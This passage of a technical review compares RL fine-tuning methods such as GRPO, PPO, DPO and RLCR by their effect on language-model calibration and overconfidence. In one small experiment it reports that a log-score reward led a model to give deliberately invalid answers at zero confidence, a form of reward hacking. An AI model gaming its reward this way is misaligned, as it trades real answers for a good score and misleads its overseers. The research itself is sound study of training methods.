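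After training, the model gave heads a probability of 4%. On test prompts about survey answers and coloured balls in an urn, training removed 80% to 92% of the sampling error beyond what chance alone would produce. It removed 56% to 69% when the prompt no longer stated the proportions. Training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.1 points. In the GlobalOpinionQA comparison by Gao and colleagues, this method had a larger error than the corrected estimator in groups of four (0.096 versus 0.074), but the two errors were practically equal in groups of eight.

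Another approach is to estimate how often the model gives each answer using responses from outside the group being scored. In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep a running estimate for each demographic group, and reward an answer more if people give it more often than the model does. Because the estimate pools many respondents and past batches, the eight responses to one prompt should have little effect on each other's rewards, so subtracting the group mean should do little harm. Combined with a reward for predicting each respondent's answer, this method reduced the divergence from human answer distributions by 34.5% compared with the prediction reward alone, and by 14.6% on new questions, at similar accuracy. Ma and colleagues used standard GRPO and did not test its two normalization steps separately.

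*SetPO* (2026) computes the ordinary advantage first and then adds each response's contribution to the group's diversity, so the diversity bonus doesn't enter the baseline. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) avoids comparisons between responses by training a model to list several plausible answers in one response. This improved coverage of the correct alternatives on medical and general questions, but models trained to give a single answer were still more accurate with their first choice. The list also lets a user who asks only once see that the model is uncertain between answers.

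## How PPO and DPO compare

Neither PPO nor DPO divides by the standard deviation of a sampled group, but models trained with either can still be overconfident. If the reward used in PPO favors confident answers, the model learns to give them. The same happens with DPO if its preference data favors confident answers. DPO also ignores how much better one response is than the other, much as standard GRPO does in a group of two.

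### A baseline without a group

PPO's value function learns the average reward from experience. After each response, training moves its prediction towards the actual reward, usually by reducing the squared error, which is smallest on average when the prediction equals the expected reward. The value function makes this prediction before the model writes its answer, so the prediction can't depend on that answer or the outcome.

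In the example of a 60% chance of rain, a report of 0.6 earns an average of −0.24 under the negative Brier score, and a report of 0.9 earns −0.33. If the model makes both reports equally often, a well-trained value function predicts −0.285.

| Report | Advantage if it rains (chance 0.6) | Advantage if it stays dry (chance 0.4) | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.125 | −0.075 | +0.045 |
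| 0.9 | +0.275 | −0.525 | −0.045 |

PPO subtracts the same baseline on rainy and dry days, so the overconfident report still receives its full penalty on dry days. A badly trained value function would only make the updates noisier here, because subtracting a fixed baseline doesn't change their average.

That holds when the advantage is simply the reward minus the prediction. Most implementations use generalized advantage estimation, which adds up the changes in predicted value from token to token and gives later changes less weight when a setting, λ, is below 1. At λ = 1, without discounting, the sum equals the reward minus the prediction. At lower settings, later predictions partly replace the reward. A good value function predicts −0.33 after the forecast "0.9", which makes the advantage depend less on the randomness of the weather, but a poor one adds its errors to the advantage. PPO's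 forecasts were well calibrated in both of Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, so such errors did little damage there.

PPO and GRPO also differ in ways unrelated to the baseline. Lian notes that PPO often includes an entropy bonus, which GRPO lacks, and that PPO trainers often include the penalty for drifting from the original model in the reward itself. GRPO keeps that penalty outside the advantage, so dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales the reward but not the penalty. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the reward counts 20 times as much relative to the penalty as it would without the division. Any of these differences could explain a difference in confidence between a PPO run and a GRPO run.

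### One scale for a whole batch

Many trainers divide advantages by a standard deviation computed over a batch of hundreds of responses to different prompts. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this and also removes the value function. Its basic algorithm needs only one response per prompt, subtracts the batch's mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation. A second version samples several responses per prompt and subtracts the group's mean before dividing by the batch's standard deviation.

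Suppose a batch has 512 unrelated events, each with a 60% chance of happening and each with one report of 0.6 and one of 0.9. The group-centred rewards are ±0.075 when the event happens and ±0.225 when it doesn't. Their standard deviation over the batch is about 0.154.

| Scale | Advantage of 0.9 if the event happens | Advantage of 0.9 if it doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (mean-centred GRPO) | +0.075 | −0.225 | −0.045 |
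| Batch | +0.49 | −1.46 | −0.29 |
| Group (standard GRPO) | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |

When advantages are scaled by the batch's standard deviation, a loss is still three times the size of a win, and the honest report scores higher. A different outcome for one event would have changed the batch's standard deviation by about 0.2% but tripled that of the event's own group.

This protection depends on having many events whose outcomes are independent. If the 512 events were rain in neighbouring towns on the same day, most would have the same outcome. The batch's standard deviation would then be close to 0.075 on a wet day and 0.225 on a dry one, and dividing by it would bring back the bias of standard GRPO. A trainer who scales by batch should therefore mix questions from different days and subjects. Batch scaling also doesn't help with rewards that depend on the rest of the group. The second version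 of REINFORCE++ still subtracts the group mean, which weakens a bonus for varied answers.

Hu and colleagues prove that dividing by the group's standard deviation is biased, but this bias differs from the one that makes forecasters overconfident. They assume that each response's reward varies independently around a common average. An unusually high reward then raises the group's standard deviation, which shrinks its own advantage. In a group of four, their formula gives an expected squared denominator of 0.56σ² for a response with an average reward and 1.31σ² for one whose reward is two standard deviations higher, where σ² is the true variance. This bias disappears as the group grows, unlike the one that causes overconfidence.

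They also warn that the advantage explodes when the rewards in a group are nearly equal. The advantage can't exceed √(G − 1), but dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify a tiny difference in reward almost without limit.

The evidence for batch scaling comes from tests of accuracy, none of which measured calibration. Hu and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using Python averaged 24.1% on five sets of competition problems when trained with REINFORCE++ and a group baseline, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. The version with a group baseline also used a different drift penalty, so batch scaling may not explain its whole advantage. When they trained on only 30 problems, GRPO reached 95% on those problems and 0% on new ones, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%.

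### When the reward prefers confident text

An unbiased update still inherits any bias in the reward. If a reward model gives even slightly higher scores for greater stated confidence, regardless of answer quality, the policy that maximizes reward always states full confidence, and PPO will move towards it.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) showed that calibration worsened after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for the cause in the reward models. They took pairs of answers that people had ranked, attached random confidence scores, and compared the rewards for the same answer with a high score (7 to 10) and a low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the high-scored version, even for answers that people had rejected. A model trained with DPO showed the same pattern when they used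 its probabilities as rewards.

Leng and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO in two ways. In one run, no prompts included a request for a confidence score. In the other, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, and the unmodified reward model rated the score along with the answer. The table gives the model's mean stated confidence on questions it answered directly, calculated as ECE plus accuracy. This calculation assumes that the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

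| Test | Before PPO | PPO | PPO with confidence requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 98.3% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| SciQ (science) | 96.6% | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 92.6% | 93.7% | 99.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 87.3% | 89.0% | 98.8% |
| Object counting | 98.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Professional knowledge | 91.1% | 91.2% | 99.6% |

Confidence rose on every test, and it rose most where the reward model had scored confidence. On GSM8K, the model trained with confidence requests got only 10.5% of the answers right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.895. ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the model's stated confidence must have been about 100% on practically every answer.

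Ordinary PPO lowered ECE for this model's direct answers on four of the six tests, for example from 0.208 to 0.173 on CommonsenseQA, although the paper describes it as making calibration worse. Accuracy had risen faster than confidence. The run with confidence requests had a higher ECE than the starting model on five of the six tests.

To test whether the reward model was causing the overconfidence, Leng and colleagues fine-tuned it to reward high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, then repeated PPO with the same prompts. ECE was lower on all six tests than with the unmodified reward model, and on CommonsenseQA it fell from 0.222 to 0.121. Both runs used the same algorithm, so the reward model must have caused much of the overconfidence.

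Newer reward models penalize expressed doubt as well. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared direct answers with versions that began with phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure". Every reward model in the study scored direct wrong answers significantly higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

The preference for confident text seems to start with people. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces it to human raters who mark down expressions of uncertainty, citing work by Zhou and colleagues from 2024 among others. It also cites a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues in which raters noticed fewer factual errors in more assertive text. Models can also write longer answers when unsure, because they qualify and elaborate. Penalizing length to stop padding may therefore remove hedges too.

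A model trained with GRPO would learn the same preference from the same reward model, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify it. Suppose eight answers are equally good, and the reward model gives 1.0 to the four plain ones and 0.9 to the four hedged ones. Mean-centred GRPO gives them advantages of +0.05 and −0.05, while standard GRPO gives +1 and −1, which is 20 times larger. If half the plain answers and half the hedged ones were wrong and lost a full point, the division would only about double the penalty for hedging. So standard GRPO should suppress hedging most on prompts where the answers differ mainly in tone. Leng and colleagues trained with PPO and DPO but not GRPO, so their experiments don't test this.

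### A pair records order, not size

For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, DPO's loss is

L = −log σ(h), where h = β × [log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))].

Here σ(h) = 1/(1 + exp(−h)), π_ref is the model before training, and β controls how far the model may move from it. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred response more than it originally did, but the loss doesn't account for how much better that response was.

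Return to the two forecasts, 0.6 and 0.9, for an event with a chance of 0.6. If a trainer labels each pair by comparing Brier scores after the event, the report of 0.9 wins 60% of the time. Let h now measure how far the model favours 0.9 over 0.6. The expected loss is

−0.6 × log σ(h) − 0.4 × log σ(−h),

which is smallest when σ(h) = 0.6, or h = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the model's preference for 0.9 over 0.6 must therefore grow by a factor of exp(0.405/0.1) = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. If the original model wrote the two reports equally often, the trained one writes 0.9 about 98% of the time.

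Replacing 0.9 with 0.99 leaves the factor at 58 because the labels stay the same. With three reports, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99, compared equally often, the optimum puts 93% of the probability on 0.99. Raising β to 1 reduces the factor for a single pair to 1.5, but the optimum still favours the wrong report. Labels based on the true probability would make the optimum favour 0.6, since it would win every comparison, but a trainer rarely knows the true probability.

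The same arithmetic applies to hedged wording. If 60% of raters prefer the plain version of an answer and 40% prefer the hedged one, the optimum at β = 0.1 almost eliminates the hedged version. Real training usually stops before the optimum and can't adjust each response separately, so these figures show the direction of the effect more than its size.

### Is two-sample GRPO the same as DPO?

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO is "secretly" DPO. With right-or-wrong rewards, a group of two teaches the model only when one answer is right and the other wrong. Apart from clipping and adjustments for length, the update is then proportional to

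∇ log π(right) − ∇ log π(wrong).

DPO's update for a pair has the same form, except that the preferred response replaces the correct one and the update is multiplied by β × σ(−h). *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) extends the result to larger groups, whose updates are positively weighted averages of these pairwise updates.

DPO gives a pair less weight as the model comes to favour the winner, and more weight when the model has learned to favour the loser. At the optimum for the forecasts, each win for 0.9 has a weight of 0.1 × 0.4 and each loss has a weight of 0.1 × 0.6. Since 0.9 wins 60% of the time, the pushes towards and away from 0.9 balance and training stops. In standard GRPO, every win and loss has the same weight, so the push towards 0.9 continues for as long as the model samples both reports, unless the drift penalty holds it back. DPO also usually trains on a fixed set of pairs,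 while GRPO samples new responses as the model changes.

Groups of more than two responses break the equivalence further. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives the example of two responses with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. In a group by themselves, their advantages under standard GRPO differ by 2. Adding responses with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 reduces the difference to about 0.9, because standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In DPO, the comparison of two responses doesn't depend on what else the model wrote. Under mean-centred GRPO, which omits the division, the advantages differ by 0.4 in both groups, the same as the difference in reward.

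Whether a group of two is harmless depends on the reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, every pair with one right and one wrong answer has a standard deviation of 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the advantages. Wu and colleagues prove that a response with reward x then has an expected advantage of x − p, where p is the success rate, whereas in a very large group it would be (x − p)/√(p(1 − p)). Standard GRPO in pairs therefore lacks the extra weight that large groups put on very easy and very hard problems. But for forecasts and for penalties on wrong answers, two is the worst group size.

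In the paper's experiments on mathematics, groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of sixteen while using one eighth as many responses and 21% of the training time. The tests measured accuracy and the share of problems solved within 32 attempts, but not confidence. The paper leaves continuous rewards, including proper scores, to future work.

### How well calibrated are DPO-trained models?

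*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on multiple-choice questions. It measured confidence as the probability a model gave to the letter of its chosen option, relative to the other letters, so the results don't cover confidence stated as a percentage or expressed through cautious wording.

| Model | Training, according to the paper | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
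|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | DPO | 62.3% | 0.195 | 0.113 |
| Olmo 2-7B | DPO | 62.1% | 0.156 | 0.067 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 63.3% | 0.201 | 0.080 |
| Vicuna-7B | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 43.4% | 0.142 | 0.060 |

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant, which flattens the probabilities without changing which option is most likely. It removed 42% to 60% of the error, so much of the error came from the probabilities being generally too sharp.

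Xiao and colleagues attribute the models' poor calibration to preference collapse, in which a model favours the preferred response more strongly than people do. In the worked example for DPO, a 60% preference in the data becomes a 98% preference in the model. They suggest that the same effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model settles on one letter whether or not it is right. The table doesn't support a ranking of DPO against reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in their origin and training data, and the team chose them partly for their poor calibration.

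Leng and colleagues measured the stated confidence of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model before and after another team trained it with DPO on general preferences. Across six tests, each run with two styles of prompt, expected calibration error (ECE) rose in six of the twelve cases and fell in the other six. When the model answered directly, its implied mean confidence changed by less than one percentage point on every test, but it had started above 90%, which left little room for an increase. In the Polymarket experiment, the DPO-trained model's forecasts were less well calibrated than those from mean-centred GRPO.

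### Confidence scores in long answers

DPO can also teach good calibration if the preference pairs reward it. *LoVeC* compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning and DPO for training models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a long answer. For DPO, both responses in a pair contained the same sentences, but the preferred one had scores from a fact-checker and the rejected one had random wrong scores. The preferred response therefore always had the target scores, rather than whichever scores a single outcome happened to favour.

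The table gives the ECE, adapted to graded correctness, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model scored either a fixed text or its own new answers, on questions about topics from chatbot conversations (WildHallucinations), people (Bios) and general entities (PopQA). The training data came only from WildHallucinations.

| Training | WildHallucinations, fixed / own text | Bios, fixed / own text | PopQA, fixed / own text |
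|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.152 / 0.151 | 0.258 / 0.261 | 0.259 / 0.278 |
| GRPO | 0.025 / 0.082 | 0.042 / 0.111 | 0.062 / 0.051 |
| DPO | 0.050 / 0.054 | 0.073 / 0.061 | 0.017 / 0.040 |

GRPO did better on two of the three sets when the texts were fixed, but DPO did better on all three when the model wrote its own texts. The main DPO runs used labels from GPT-4o, while GRPO used a frozen copy of the model being trained as its fact checker. DPO did slightly worse when its labels came from such a copy instead, so part of its success came from GPT-4o being the better checker.

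*LoVeC*'s GRPO kept the division by the standard deviation, yet its ECE on the fixed WildHallucinations texts fell steadily during training, from 0.152 to 0.025. The distortion should be weaker here than with a single forecast, because the reward averages over all the sentences in an answer and the answers in a group can make different claims. The standard deviation therefore doesn't depend on one shared outcome. If every answer in a group made the same single claim, the theory would predict the usual push towards the extremes. *LoVeC* has no run without the division, so mean-centred GRPO might have done better still.

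The last table sets PPO, REINFORCE++ and DPO beside the versions of GRPO.

| Algorithm | Scale of the advantage | Known bias | Evidence on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward minus a learned prediction, often divided by a batch's standard deviation | Errors of the value function when λ is below 1 | Calibrated forecasts with a proper score; near-total certainty with a biased reward model (Leng and colleagues) |
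| REINFORCE++ | Standard deviation of the batch | Small in large batches of unrelated prompts | None; tests of accuracy only (Hu and colleagues) |
| Mean-centred GRPO and RLOO | The reward's own scale | None with ordinary rewards, apart from a constant factor | Calibrated forecasts in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments |
| Standard GRPO | Standard deviation of the group | Pushes forecasts towards 0% and 100% | Three comparisons with and without the division; good calibration in *LoVeC* |
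| Standard GRPO in groups of two | +1, −1 or 0 | Keeps only the order of the rewards | None; tests of accuracy only (Wu and colleagues) |
| DPO | No advantage; the order of each pair | Ignores the size of the difference | Overconfident option probabilities (Xiao and colleagues); good calibration with fact-checked pairs (*LoVeC*) |

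## Dropping the division and training for calibration: gains and costs

Leaving out the division removes the bias in forecasts, but it can slow learning on right-or-wrong problems. When a trainer adds several rewards together, the model may also never learn the smallest one. Leaving out the division doesn't help when the reward treats confident and hesitant errors the same. Correcting that requires a reward or an advantage that depends on the model's confidence.

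### The division as a step size for each prompt

A training step moves the model in a straight line along the gradient, but the gradient changes along the way. The faster it changes (the higher the curvature), the shorter the step has to be. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that the division adapts the step to the curvature of each prompt.

Their analysis covers right-or-wrong rewards. They assume each question has exactly one correct response and each response's logit is a linear function of the model's parameters. If the model succeeds with probability p, the variance of the reward is V = p(1 − p), and the curvature of the success rate is at most 4X²V, where X bounds the size of the response features. V is small for prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, so a large update on them is safe.

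The curvature bound has to hold over the whole step. Within a distance of √V/X from the starting point, the curvature is at most (5/2)X²√V. A standard safe step size is one over that bound, which is a constant divided by √V, as in GRPO. The curvature at the starting point alone would seem to call for dividing by V.

To prove a result about convergence, Ge and colleagues also assume that the gradients of different prompts are at right angles, so that learning one prompt doesn't disturb another. Without the division, the smallest expected squared gradient on a prompt within T steps is at most

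2n(1 − p₀)X²/T,

where n is the number of prompts and p₀ is the starting success rate. The division multiplies this bound by 5/2 times the average standard deviation during training. The bound therefore improves if that average is below 0.4, the standard deviation at a success rate of 20% or 80%. Both results are upper bounds, so a lower one suggests faster learning but doesn't guarantee it.

In the experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), with a group of eight sampled answers per problem. Every method used the learning rate that worked best without the division. The table shows final accuracy averaged over three runs.

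| Scale of the advantage | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| Batch's standard deviation | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| No division | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

Dividing by the standard deviation added two to four points, whereas it made practically no difference in the earlier comparison on competition mathematics. The gap appeared only after about 100 iterations, when success rates on different problems had spread out. The condition on the average standard deviation already held before then, so meeting it is not enough to produce a gain.

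A 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68% of its training problems scored 85.9% with the division and 86.1% without it, a smaller difference than the variation of about 0.6 points between runs. On a harder training set, training with the division led to a score about six points higher on the AMC competition problems, but that was a single run on a small test. The division's effect is also limited with groups of eight, because it can change the relative weight of two mixed groups by a factor of at most 1.5.

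Ge and colleagues also propose IS-GRPO, which samples prompts with probability proportional to the standard deviation of their rewards, then divides the advantages by that standard deviation. The two steps cancel on average, so the update has the same direction as in mean-centred GRPO and gives no extra weight to very easy or very hard prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 87.1% with this method, partly because training no longer used responses on problems the model had already solved.

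None of these experiments measured confidence, and the argument does not apply to forecasts. With right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation √V depends only on the prompt and the model, so it can serve as a step size. When a group forecasts one event, the standard deviation also depends on the outcome, so dividing by it changes which reported probability training favours.

### When a trainer adds several rewards together

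*GDPO* provides the strongest experimental case for the division. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools. The model earned up to 1 point for following the required output format and between −3 and 3 points for the correctness of its tool calls. The results are averages over five runs.

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Standard GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
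| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model learned to call tools almost as accurately but never learned the format. The paper attributes the failure to unstable training. The scales of the two rewards may also have contributed, as two groups of four responses show:

| How the responses differ | Advantage of the best response, no division | Advantage of the best response, standard GRPO |
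|---|---|---|
| Only one has the right format | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Only one has correct tool calls (3 points against −3) | +4.50 | +1.73 |

The division gives both training signals the same strength, and without it the format signal is one-sixth as strong. A weaker signal would explain slow learning but not a fall from 4.7% to zero, so scale is unlikely to be the whole cause. A run without the division but with a heavier format reward would help distinguish the explanations.

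Standard GRPO has its own problem with summed rewards. Suppose a group of two has two right-or-wrong rewards. A response that beats the other on both gets the same advantage as one that beats it on a single reward, because only the sign of the difference in totals remains. GDPO normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

A = (r₁ − m₁)/s₁ + (r₂ − m₂)/s₂,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of each reward in the group. A response that wins on both rewards now gets twice the advantage. The method finally subtracts the batch's mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

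Normalizing each reward separately does not preserve every distinction between responses. Suppose three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The two normalized rewards are exact opposites, so they cancel and every advantage is zero, as in GRPO, where all three totals are equal. *GDPO* gives this example but incorrectly states that the advantages would not be zero.

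GDPO's formula can harm calibration. If one of the rewards is a proper score for an uncertain event, dividing it by its own standard deviation within the group brings back the push towards 0% and 100%, and normalizing the other rewards separately doesn't prevent this.

### Adding a Brier score to correctness

Rescaling the advantage can't make a reward depend on confidence if it didn't already. RLCR, the method from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead changes the reward by subtracting the Brier score of the stated confidence c from the usual 1 or 0 for correctness. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model honestly reports c = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer that is sure to be wrong therefore earns 0 when given with 0% confidence. The expected reward rises with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and report its true chance.

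The log score does not have this property:

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward, Brier score | Expected reward, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | +0.30 |

With the log score, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns more on average than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. To prevent this, the bonus for being right must be at least as large as the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one, at every confidence level c. Under the Brier score this difference is (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. Under the log score it grows without limit as c approaches zero, so no finite bonus is large enough.

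A bounded score can still fail if the trainer gives it too much weight. RLCR's reward is right at the limit, because at zero confidence the Brier penalty is 1 larger for a correct answer than for a wrong one, which exactly cancels the reward of 1 for being correct. If a trainer doubled the Brier term, a model that gave its best answer and honestly reported its probability p of being correct would expect a reward of p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below one half. The model would then do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

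A small experiment in the RLCR paper produced this failure. A model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and was asked to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the Brier score, the model was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. With the log score, it almost always gave the invalid answer, so it had perfect calibration and an accuracy of zero. On real questions, the log score did not cause this collapse, but accuracy was 2.6 points lower than with the Brier score.

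In the main experiments, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would face real uncertainty. They also trained on mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
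| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point. On six other question sets, the model trained on HotpotQA with RLCR had an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, and it was slightly more accurate. An ECE of 0.21 is still large, and on unfamiliar questions the RLCR model sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers.

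Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis. A separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, trained to judge the first model's answers, came close to RLCR's calibration. On mathematics, the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.67, but it requires running a second large model.

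The team left out the division by the group's standard deviation, following the Polymarket experiments by Turtel and colleagues. This choice probably matters here too. When all the answers to a question are the same, they are all right or all wrong, so the stated confidences are effectively forecasts of one event, and the division would push them to the extremes. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the correctness bonus accounts for most of the standard deviation, so the distortion should be much smaller.

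Stated confidence also rose in the right-or-wrong runs, which did not use the division, so the division may not be necessary for overconfidence. On the six other sets of questions, the implied mean confidence rose from about 93% before training to practically 100%, while accuracy barely changed. In the work on CAPO, relative calibration likewise fell without the division.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

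RLCR's guarantee concerns the best possible policy, but *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that accuracy and calibration conflict during training. If a model is overconfident but tends to be more confident when it is right, raising its accuracy shifts probability towards right responses, which also raises its average confidence. Calibration requires lower average confidence, so the paper concludes that the two gradients conflict.

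The proof treats the calibration target, which is the model's accuracy, as fixed, even though training is raising it. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and states 90% confidence when right and 80% when wrong. Its mean confidence is 84%, which is 44 points above its accuracy. If training raises its accuracy to 50% and nothing else changes, its mean confidence rises to 85%, but the gap shrinks to 35 points. The proof includes the one-point rise in confidence but not the ten-point rise in accuracy. If the calibration loss is the squared gap and the target moves with the model's accuracy, the conflict disappears, because a small step towards higher accuracy never widens the gap for an overconfident model.

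A more practical reason to separate the goals is that an algorithm with one advantage per response can credit or blame the wrong tokens. Under RLCR, correct reasoning gets less credit if the model's stated confidence then scores poorly. The paper's method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), has the model write its reasoning and answer first and its confidence afterwards. It computes one advantage from correctness, which it applies only to the reasoning and answer, and another from the confidence reward, which it applies only to the confidence tokens.

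The confidence reward is the negative distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target combines the share of correct answers in the group with the correctness of the response itself. The share varies less than a single result, and including the response's own correctness trains the model to distinguish its better answers from its worse ones.

DCPO keeps the division in both advantages. The division adds no bias when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, because the distance between the reported confidence and its target changes at the same rate in both cases. But this distance is not a proper score, so if the target gives equal weight to its two parts, a model that is right 70% of the time and can't tell which answers are right does best by reporting about 85%.

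The team compared the methods on five sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen3-8B without its extended reasoning mode.

| Training | Confidence measured from | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Standard GRPO | Stated number | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Stated number | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| C²GSPG | Token probabilities | 57.6% | 0.230 |
| DCPO | Stated number | 60.8% | 0.128 |
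| DCPO without separate advantages | Stated number | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for separation, since removing it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the ECE. It is less clear how much accuracy RLCR loses. It scored 3.9 points below GRPO, but only 0.9 below GRPO when that model also had to state its confidence as a number. Results were similar on three sets of programming problems, where DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and lowered ECE from 0.287 to 0.175. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the division.

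Liu, Wang and Xu (2025), in *C²GSPG*, reach the opposite conclusion about conflict. They take a response's confidence c to be the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which removes the effect of length. To the usual objective they add

β × [r log c + (1 − r) log(1 − c)],

where r is the right-or-wrong reward and β sets the strength of the term. It makes right responses more likely and wrong ones less likely, just as the advantage does, so the two never disagree about a response's direction. In DCPO's analysis, by contrast, calibration concerns the model's average confidence, which can be too high even if its right answers deserve more.

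The added term penalizes confident errors most. A wrong response gets a push of −9β at 90% confidence and −β at 50%, while every right response gets +β. If responses of some kind are right with probability p, the pushes balance when confidence equals p, so the term rewards calibration as well as correctness. When rewards can take more than two values, the term and the advantage can conflict. To compensate, the method rescales the rewards and limits the term.

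C²GSPG, citing Bereket and Leskovec, omits the division by the standard deviation and instead divides each advantage by 1 − c. Compared with GRPO in the DCPO comparison, it lowered ECE only from 0.248 to 0.230 but raised AUC from 0.749 to 0.815. It therefore helped more with separating right answers from wrong ones than with the overall level of confidence. Its accuracy was 2.8 points lower than GRPO's.

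### Confidence from token probabilities or from agreement

*SCARL* (Ke, Zhou and Wu, 2026) reweights the advantages and leaves the reward unchanged. It converts each response's total log probability into a share of the group's confidence, so that the shares add up to 1. It then multiplies a right response's advantage by a weight proportional to one minus its share, and a wrong response's advantage by a weight proportional to its share. The weights average 1 among the right responses and also among the wrong ones.

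| Response | Share of confidence | Weight on its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right, confident | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Right, hesitant | 0.1 | 1.29 |
| Wrong, confident | 0.3 | 1.50 |
| Wrong, hesitant | 0.1 | 0.50 |

Training therefore strengthens rare right answers and corrects confident errors hardest. For Qwen3-4B trained with DAPO, which keeps the division, SCARL raised the share of competition problems solved within 32 attempts from 67.1% to 69.5%. It also left token entropy about twice as high. The model's probabilities became better at separating right responses from wrong ones, as the gap in log probability between them grew from 0.65 to 1.06 standard deviations. Ke and colleagues didn't measure ECE or stated confidence, so whether the model would hedge more appropriately is unknown.

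Calibration learned on one subject may also not carry over to another. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics. Its ECE was 0.054 on one set of mathematics problems but 0.730 on factual questions from Natural Questions. Their remedy, test-time calibration learning, trains the model on the new questions without using the correct answers. The model answers each question 32 times. Its most common answer counts as correct, and the target confidence for each answer is the share of samples that agree with it. These shares come from a slowly updated record of earlier answers, so that the targets don't simply follow the model's latest guesses.

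On the factual questions, this lowered ECE from 0.730 to 0.290 and raised accuracy from 12.6% to 15.0%. The method depends on the model's errors being inconsistent. If a model gives the same wrong date all 32 times, training teaches it to be certain of that date.

Like DCPO, the method applies separate advantages to the answer and the confidence, but it only subtracts the group mean. Also dividing by the standard deviation would do less harm here than with forecasts, because the target is a known share instead of a single random outcome.

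The methods address two different faults, the scale of the advantage and its indifference to confidence:

| Method | Fault it addresses | Divides by the group's standard deviation? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred GRPO | Scale | No |
| IS-GRPO | Scale, through the choice of prompts | Yes, but the sampling offsets it |
| GDPO | Scale, when rewards are summed | Yes, for each reward |
| RLCR | Indifference to confidence | No |
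| DCPO | Indifference to confidence, and credit to the wrong tokens | Yes, for each reward |
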